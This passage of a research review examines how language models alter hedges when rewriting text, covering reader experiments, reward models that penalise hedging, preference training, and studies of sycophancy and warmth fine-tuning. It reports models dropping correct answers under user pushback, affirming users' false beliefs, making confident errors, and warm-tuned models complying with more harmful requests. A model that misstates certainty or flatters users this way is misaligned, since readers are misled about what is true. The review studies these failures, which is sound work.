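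The groups were small. Zhou and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out careless ones, which probably makes readers look better at using hedges than they are.

### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger preregistered experiment with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

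In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
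| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willing to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges lowered readers' agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by about 9. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges produced smaller differences that were not significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

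These results are weaker evidence for first-person hedges than they seem. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the others, a significant difference. This matters for rewriting because hedges in reports and papers are mostly impersonal.

People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and more accurate on both than people who never saw a hedge. Seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful with all of the system's answers.

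People also differed in why they thought the AI was unsure. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system was unable to answer that question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or that its makers had restricted medical advice. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting sources than those who saw first-person hedges (51.5% against 41.3%), and less likely to blame the AI itself (7.4% against 20.7%). Changing "the evidence is unclear" to "I'm not sure" may therefore change what readers see as the source of the uncertainty, even if the amount of doubt stays the same.

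### What people think a model knows

A model's wording can leave out information that would help the reader. The model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but users normally don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants, all in the United States, judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

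The AUC measures how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

People also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were. In the tests with GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. But Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, so anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on this set.

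In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their confidence rose at each step, for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]").

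Length complicates the findings on defensive writing, because self-review made paragraphs much longer as well as more qualified. The caveats might lower readers' confidence while the extra length raises it, and none of these experiments tested both together in a paragraph of research.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probability, by keeping only the ratings where the two already agreed, such as "not sure" with a low probability. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so nobody had spent time with a system that always hedged appropriately.

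Even in the simulation, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They usually didn't know the subject, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Readers who doubt an answer because of a hedge still need somewhere to find a better one. People in the medical experiment could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

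### How far beliefs move

Wording can affect whether someone relies on an answer, and can also make them slightly more or less sure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a preregistered experiment with 304 Americans. Participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100, read an AI response to each, and rated it again. The responses were hedged, plain or emphatic, and contained either little or much supporting detail.

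The researchers defined

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who drops from 70 to 40 after the AI calls a claim false has a shift of −1 × (40 − 70) = 30. Because that person has also crossed the midpoint, the change counts as a belief switch too.

Detailed responses in a plain tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Emphatic responses also shifted beliefs towards the AI's view, but they were less effective at getting people to switch sides. Belem and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that more confident outputs change beliefs more. That is only partly right, because the plain tone did at least as well as the emphatic one. Boosters also added little to a plain statement in the trivia game.

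Belem and colleagues also cite *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) for the same point. That paper defines belief offloading as using an outside resource, such as an AI system, to form, keep or revise a belief. The concept helps explain why a chatbot's wording might matter after the conversation ends, but the definition is not evidence that confident wording changes beliefs more than hedged wording does.

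People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of responses, and did so more often when the AI hedged. Some had misunderstood which side the AI was on. When Wu and colleagues used the position that participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so moving away from its position on those meant moving away from the truth.

### Lost hedges and surplus hedges

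The experiments provide good evidence that people rely more on a chatbot's answer when it doesn't express doubt. Three of them found this using different tasks and measures. The evidence for rewritten documents is less direct, because none of the experiments gave readers an X-ray report or an abstract with a single "may" removed. Readers might not notice so small a change, or might discount it because of the surrounding text.

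Unnecessary hedges also have drawbacks, though fewer studies have measured them. The four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs found the heavily qualified versions harder to read. In the medical experiment, people spent 2.23 minutes on questions where the AI used an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on the others. They may have spent some of those extra 23 seconds on useful checking.

A more serious worry is that unnecessary hedging leads people to reject sound conclusions. Belem and colleagues warn that lost certainty "may obscure well-supported conclusions", but they did not test this on readers. The best evidence is an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, which compares how often people answered correctly when the AI was right or wrong, and when it did or did not hedge.

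| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge raised readers' accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If the AI is wrong half the time, the gain slightly outweighs the loss. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the effects stayed the same, hedging at random would lower accuracy by 0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2, or about 9 points. For first-person hedges, the loss would be about 2 points.

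The effects would probably change, because people would learn to trust a more accurate system. But the calculation shows why "more hedging is safer" is a poor rule. Extra hedges help most when the underlying claims are often wrong, and they do more harm as the claims become more reliable. Hedges that match the strength of the evidence avoid much of this trade-off, as the results for the accurate-wording group in the trivia game showed.

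None of these studies tested whether readers overlook a sound conclusion among several paragraphs of caveats.

### Artificial tasks and American readers

All four experiments recruited people in the United States and used English. Conventions for hedging differ between languages and cultures, so a phrase that leads an American reader to check an answer with a search engine might sound like ordinary politeness to a reader elsewhere.

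The tasks also left out much of what people normally use to judge a claim. Zhou and colleagues and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. A radiologist reading a colleague's report, by contrast, knows the subject and perhaps the colleague, and may notice when the wording is too firm. Participants had little at stake, since a wrong answer about someone else's illness did them no harm. In the belief experiment, the scale didn't allow a rating of exactly 50, so an undecided person who moved from 51 to 49 counted as having switched sides.

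Readers also disagree about what a hedge means, which averages can obscure. In the trivia game, 11 of the 25 people relied on "I think it's". Only 6 relied on "It is probable it's", while 17 relied on "It is likely it's", although many editors would use "probable" and "likely" interchangeably. The exact gap is uncertain with so few people, but a rewrite that its editor considers faithful could still change what many readers do.

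## Whether preference training causes the changes

People rely far less on a hedged answer than on a plain one. If the raters who compare answers during preference training also favor plain answers, models could learn from them to drop hedges. For this to explain the rewriting results, raters would have to reject hedged answers more often, and reward models trained on their choices would have to score those answers lower. Language models trained on the scores would then have to hedge less when answering questions, and the change would have to carry over to rewriting other people's sentences. There is good evidence for the reward model step but much less for the later ones.

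### What raters chose

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for hedges. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a statistically significant but small difference. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 53% of the texts containing a hedge would be rejected ones (5.02 / 9.49), compared with 50% if hedges were equally common in both.

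Raters showed no corresponding preference for boosters, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). By the same calculation, raters rejected texts with boosters about 52% of the time, so these rates alone barely distinguish boosters from hedges. The difference was clearer in direct comparisons, where raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than boosted ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

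This evidence doesn't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Models hedge more often when they are wrong, so raters may have rejected wrong answers that happened to contain a hedge. A cleaner test would show raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in the hedge. The data are also several years old, and one of the four datasets is synthetic.

### What a reward model learned

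Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The mean score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for those with a booster and −1.86 for those with a hedge.

Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, a gap of 5.89 points means a rater would choose the plain opening over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. The raters' actual preference was much weaker. The unusual test may explain part of the difference, since a reward model trained on full answers has rarely been trained on replies that stop after "I think it's". The model may also rely heavily on an easy cue like a hedge when there is no answer to score.

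Training a language model on these scores would favor deleting "may" but, because boosters scored low, not adding "clearly". This matches the chain of X-ray rewrites in which effusions that "may be present" became ones that "are present".

### Newer reward models still penalise hedges

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAssistant's reward model and four others that are at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. The questions covered school mathematics, general knowledge and academic subjects, and the answers came in a plain form ("The answer is…") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

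For a reward model that is capable of judging the question, Fein and colleagues define the ideal ranking as

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

where r is the score. Some invented scores show why the order of the last two matters. Suppose the four kinds of answer earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A language model with probability p of being right can expect 3p points from a plain answer and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from a hedged one. The plain answer pays better only when p is above 0.5, so the model learns to hedge when it is probably wrong.

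If the last two scores are swapped, a plain wrong answer earns 1 point and a hedged wrong answer earns 0. The plain answer then has an expected score of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and the hedged one has 2p. The plain answer always has the higher expected score, so the model learns never to hedge, however low p is.

The real reward models were mostly closer to the swapped version. In the table, the "penalty" is the drop, in percentage points, in how often a reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer had a hedge. The last two columns cover MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and show how often a hedged wrong answer scored higher than the same answer stated plainly. "Repaired" refers to a correction that Fein and colleagues applied.

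| Reward model | Penalty, original | Penalty, repaired | Hedged wrong answer scored higher, original | Hedged wrong answer scored higher, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |

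The average penalty was 22.6 points. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, but its accuracy on these questions was barely above chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

In one clear exception, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong answers. These tests also used a strong hedge, "I'm not entirely sure". "May" or "suggests" might lower an answer's score much less, just as readers in the trivia game treated mild and strong hedges very differently.

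### Removing one direction

A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and then computes the score from them, usually as a weighted sum. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the activations just before the score:

1. They gave the reward model pairs of answers with the same content, one hedged and one plain, and recorded the activations at the end of each.
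2. They averaged the activations for the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the plain ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that corresponds roughly to hedging.
3. For each new answer, with activations h, they removed the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

For example, with just two activations, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and h_new = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Now p · h_new = 0, so that direction can no longer affect the score.

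The method needs some labelled examples but no retraining. It nearly eliminated the penalty, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

But the repair also affected questions that the four newer reward models could answer. On these questions, they had originally scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 84% of the time. After the repair, they did so between 55% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A language model trained on these scores might start hedging on things it knows. The repaired models still scored plain answers higher more often on questions they could answer than on questions they couldn't, so their scores still reflected some of their uncertainty.

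Fein and colleagues also added the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. They checked whether a reward model gave its highest score to "high" mainly on questions it got right. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. Some of what looks like bias is evidently useful information, so a developer would have to tune the removal for each reward model.

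They did not train a language model on the repaired scores, which leaves open whether the repair would change what a chatbot writes.

### Training with a repaired reward model

Researchers did take that step for numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to each answer in a benchmark. Reward models generally scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, even if it was the worse answer of its pair.

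To correct this, Leng and colleagues made high-confidence and low-confidence versions of both the better and the worse answer in each pair. They fine-tuned the reward model to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one for the better answer, and below it for the worse answer. They then used the reward model to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

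The most informative comparison is between two training runs that included prompts asking for a confidence rating, one using the original reward model and the other using the repaired one. The repaired reward model produced language models whose stated confidence was better calibrated. Compared with ordinary PPO, it lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points on a set of mathematics problems.

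This comparison changed the reward model and kept the prompts the same, so it is better causal evidence than any before-and-after comparison of released models. But it concerns a number that the prompt requested. A model might learn to write "Confidence: 4" when it is unsure and still change "may reduce" to "reduces" in a summary.

Leng and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

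r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 rises to 1.9 if the model stated 90% confidence and falls to 1.2 if it stated 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 falls to 0.1 at 90% confidence and rises to 0.8 at 20%. The method needs no reference answers, but it treats an above-average score as evidence of a good answer, so the reward model's other mistakes still affect training.

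Preference training doesn't always make stated confidence less reliable. Ulmer and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2023) in which the confidence that models stated as numbers became better calibrated after RLHF, while their internal probabilities became less well calibrated.

### Wording before and after preference training

If preference training removes hedges, a model should hedge less after it. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after RLHF. All three received multiple-choice questions, mostly with an instruction to express certainty or doubt. The base and fine-tuned versions used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF version did the reverse.

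The RLHF models' preference for boosters is compatible with the reward model's low scores for them. The instructions encouraged some expression of certainty, so a plain answer was often not an option, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored boosters well above hedges. The preference persisted at the maximum temperature, so less random word choice doesn't fully explain it.

This is direct evidence about wording, but it comes from one family of very old models. Zhou and colleagues also compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, but that comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training because the chat versions had both.

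### Internal confidence and accuracy

Work from 2026 uses newer open models but mostly measures something other than wording. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their released chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token (a word or part of a word). These were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat versions. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. Accuracy also fell by 7 to 11 percentage points.

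A token's probability doesn't measure how sure the text sounds. A model can give every word of "I think it might be Oslo" a probability of 0.97. The result therefore shows that post-training makes models give higher probability to particular answers, including wrong ones, but it doesn't show that they hedge less.

The result also depends a good deal on the prompt format. Chat models normally receive questions between special markers, so Huang and colleagues repeated the test without the markers.

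| Model | Base | Chat version, usual format | Chat version, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

In Huang and colleagues' counts, dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These results don't really support their conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. Even without the chat format, though, the models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

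For preference training in particular, they point to a property of DPO. Let Δ measure how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one since training began. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

where β is a constant and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). As Δ grows, the loss gets closer to zero but never reaches it. Training can therefore always lower the loss a little by widening the gap, even when the model has no knowledge that would tell the two answers apart.

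To see how much this matters, Huang and colleagues continued DPO training on the chat version of Mistral 7B. Confident errors rose from 1,615 at the start to 1,630 after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight. With a limit on how far the gap could grow, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, 35% fewer than without the limit. So heavy preference training can increase confident errors, and changing the objective can prevent much of the increase. But a single pass had little effect, and Huang and colleagues call the longer run a stress test.

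### Agreement with the user

Studies of sycophancy help separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families. They measured each model's lead (how much it favoured its own answer over another option) and the push from a user's claim (how much of the lead the claim removed). A model switches to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

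Counting changed answers can therefore mislead. In a hypothetical example, a base model's answer has a lead of 1 and a claim reduces that lead by 1.5, so the answer changes. After training, the lead is 4 and the same claim reduces it by 2, so the answer stays the same even though the claim has a larger effect. In the real models, post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") mostly appeared after post-training. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage.

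Reward models have a bias that could encourage this behaviour. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions the models could otherwise answer. But this bias can't explain behaviour already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the reward model is used.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied how a user's certainty affects whether a model agrees. A user might say "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" and ask for a yes or no. In four open model families, the base models agreed with both versions about equally often, but the fully post-trained models agreed with the tentative version 10 to 28 percentage points more often.

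Many recent commercial models also agreed less with "right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", by 28 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 32 for Claude Fable 5. None of the open models did this at any stage. Parikh suggests that commercial developers may use a training step that the open recipes lack, and notes that one lab changed its training objective after the GPT-4o sycophancy incident in 2025. Small open models may therefore be a poor guide to why GPT-6 Astra weakens claims.

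Yao and colleagues read the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and Parikh counted "yes" answers, so neither study measured how certain the models' own text sounded. The studies are useful here mainly because they show that "post-training" covers several steps, which can have opposite effects.

### What a penalty on hedges can't explain

A penalty on hedges fits many of the rewrites that strengthened a claim well. Models often removed a hedge without adding a booster, leaving the kind of plain statement that the OpenAssistant reward model scored highest.

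Preference training that penalized all hedges doesn't explain the weakened rewrites well. It should have made softening less likely, yet GPT-6 Astra softened many claims in the peer-review revisions. It also can't explain why GPT-5.4 tended to strengthen X-ray sentences but weaken findings it rewrote as news.

Preference training could still explain the changes, because OpenAI's reward models may differ from the open ones and may now favour caveats. This is quite possible, especially if a developer trained on scores like those the AI reviewers gave in the revision experiments. But preference training could explain a change in either direction, so researchers can't use it to predict the direction without measuring what the reward favours, and OpenAI keeps its reward models private.

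A preference for long answers is another possible cause of extra caveats, since caveats add words. The open reward models provide little evidence for this. The OpenAssistant model did favour long answers, but some newer ones penalise them. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% of the time when Fein and colleagues had padded it.

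Answering questions also differs from rewriting in whose doubt the text expresses. A model that answers "I'm not sure, but I think it's Oslo" is expressing its own doubt, but when it paraphrases "The drug may reduce relapse", the doubt is the author's and a faithful paraphrase has to keep it. A reward model could penalise doubt in answers and still score a faithful paraphrase highly, because the prompt includes the source. The reward-model tests by Zhou, Fein, Leng and their colleagues all used answers to prompts and did not compare faithful paraphrases with strengthened ones.

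One of the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched contains comparisons between summaries, which are much closer to rewriting. They report the results for all four datasets together, so it isn't clear whether raters rejected hedged summaries more often. Belem and colleagues discuss post-training as a possible cause of the changes they measured, but say existing studies don't establish that it is the cause.

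### Genre, belief and the request

Models may have learned much of their wording before preference training began. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in several kinds of text and found that the mix varied widely. For example, "100%" was especially common in newspapers, while "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments. Expressions that were more frequent in these texts also tended to be more frequent in chatbots' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't check whether the chatbots had trained on those texts, and some expressions may be common in both because they are common in English.

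Genre conventions could explain why Claude and Gemini strengthened claims more in news rewrites than in paraphrases, but they don't easily explain the X-ray results. Belem and colleagues note that radiologists have well-established ways to express degrees of doubt, so a model that copied the genre should have kept the hedges. Perhaps the models switched to a more general explanatory style, but nobody has shown that they did.

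Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause. Ulmer and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more boosters than hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. In all but one dataset, however, most of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance may be smaller or larger than it looks.

A model might also strengthen claims that match its own views and weaken claims that don't. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models whether they supported each scientific finding and how sure they were, then comparing a combined score from the two answers with how the model had changed the finding's certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is too small to be meaningful, and this explanation predicts a positive one.

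That is good evidence that belief was not the main cause of the changes in those rewrites, provided the models reported their beliefs accurately. It applies less to peer-review revisions, where the prompt invites the model to assess the evidence. Most of the GPT-6 Astra retractions that human checkers agreed on were warranted, so the model's judgement of a claim probably affected those revisions.

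The request clearly affects the result. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra retracted far more claims when asked to address a reviewer's concerns than when asked to polish. Ulmer and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave six chatbots the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings. With no setting, most of the models expressed certainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

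But Claude Opus 5.5 retracted very few claims when given the same instructions as GPT-6 Astra, so training must have made the two models respond differently. This comparison doesn't show which part of training caused the difference.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could use an open model family to test directly whether preference training causes the changes. They would make several copies of one model that has finished supervised fine-tuning. One copy would go through the usual preference training. A second would train on the same data, balanced so that hedges were equally common in chosen and rejected answers of similar quality. A third would train on data that favoured unnecessary caveats. All the copies would need the same amount of training and answers of similar length, and the researchers should repeat each run several times to allow for chance.

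The base model, the fine-tuned starting model and every copy would then rewrite the same sentences. Half the sentences should contain hedges and half should not, so that the models have room both to remove hedges and to add them. The requests should include a paraphrase, a news version, a light polish and a revision for peer review. People should check a sample of the results without knowing which model wrote them, because an LLM judge may have had similar preference training.

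The rival explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Penalty on hedges in preference data | The usual training increases strengthening, and balanced data largely prevents it |
| Reward for caveats | The copy trained to favour caveats softens claims even when the request doesn't invite criticism |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The starting model already strengthens claims more than the base model, and the copies differ little |
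| Genre habits from pretraining | The base model strengthens claims too, especially in news |
| The model's beliefs | All versions strengthen claims they accept and weaken claims they doubt |
| The request | Results differ more between requests than between copies |

Several causes could matter at once, and the design would show roughly how much each contributes. Each copy would need to rewrite about 570 sentences to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in strengthened rewrites from 27% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer sentences would be enough if the researchers compared the copies sentence by sentence.

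Testing the base model fairly would be the hardest part. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually show them a few worked examples. If the examples drop hedges, the base model will probably drop them too. The researchers would have to use examples that keep the source's level of certainty, and check whether different examples change the result.

A positive result would still apply only to the model family tested, and Parikh's findings suggest that commercial models may behave differently. OpenAI could run a cheaper version on GPT-6 Astra by giving the rewriting tasks to copies of the model saved before and after each training stage. This would show at which stage the softening appeared, but OpenAI would need to retrain the model with a changed reward to find out why.

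## Models trained on purpose to sound warm

Preference training changes many things about a model at once, so it is hard to tell what causes any one habit. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone. They trained five models to sound warmer, then tested whether the models still got their facts right.

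### Making and scoring warmth

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, equally from six types of exchange, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They instructed GPT-4o to make every reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts, then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

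They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

Their warmth score uses GPT-2, a small and very old language model, to estimate how probable a text is after different openings. The warm openings are "My friend said" and the same phrase with "lover", "mentor" or "idol". The cold ones are "The stranger said" and versions with "enemy", "examiner" or "dictator". In simplified form,

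warmth(x) = log P(x | warm opening) − log P(x | cold opening)

A reply scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it is twice as probable after the warm openings as after the others, and 0 if it is equally probable after both.

The score therefore measures whether a text resembles what people close to each other say, which may not match how kind it seems to a reader. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people rate the empathy of different answers to the same question. When they used the score to pick the more empathetic of two answers, it agreed with the human ratings only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. But empathy and warmth aren't identical, and Ibrahim and colleagues also used human raters, who found the retrained models warmer than the originals.

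### More wrong answers

The models answered 500 questions each from tests of general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked their free-text answers.

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. The increase was largest on the medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on general knowledge (4.9 points).

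The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the results for each one. The figures below show each model's rise in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four tests.

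| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong belief | Sad user with wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it for Mistral and GPT-4o. The published paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, which fits Mistral and Qwen in most conditions but is too high for GPT-4o.

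The "wrong belief" columns come from questions such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs. That figure seems to count all errors on these questions, and warm models made more errors even when the user suggested no answer. The gap was 11.0 points with a stated belief and 7.6 without one, so the belief accounts for only about 3.4 points. Warmth training did make the models more sycophantic, but the 40% figure overstates the increase.

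### What each control rules out

The models' scores barely changed on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exceptions were on MMLU, where Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o lost about two points. Damage to general abilities therefore can't explain the larger models' errors, and a developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

Answer length explains very little of the rise in errors. Warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often, but warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

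Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on a standard test, so a general loss of safeguards is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. But after warmth training, Llama 70B's refusals of medical prompts fell from 633 of 14,000 to 50, and Llama 8B's fell from 708 to 56. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from the medical error rates. If the original Llamas had declined the hardest questions, the warm ones were scored on a harder set, though the drop in refusals amounts to less than 5% of the medical prompts.

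The refusal result may not hold for other models either. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training on similar warm rewrites made some small models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The most important control was "cold" training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. Depending on the model and condition, error rates rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13. So neither fine-tuning itself nor the choice of conversations explains the warm models' loss of accuracy.

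Cold training also helps address the concern that GPT-4o introduced factual mistakes while making the replies warmer. The researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any such mistakes should mostly have carried over, yet the cold models did not get much worse. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o are harder to compare because the cold version was unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step).

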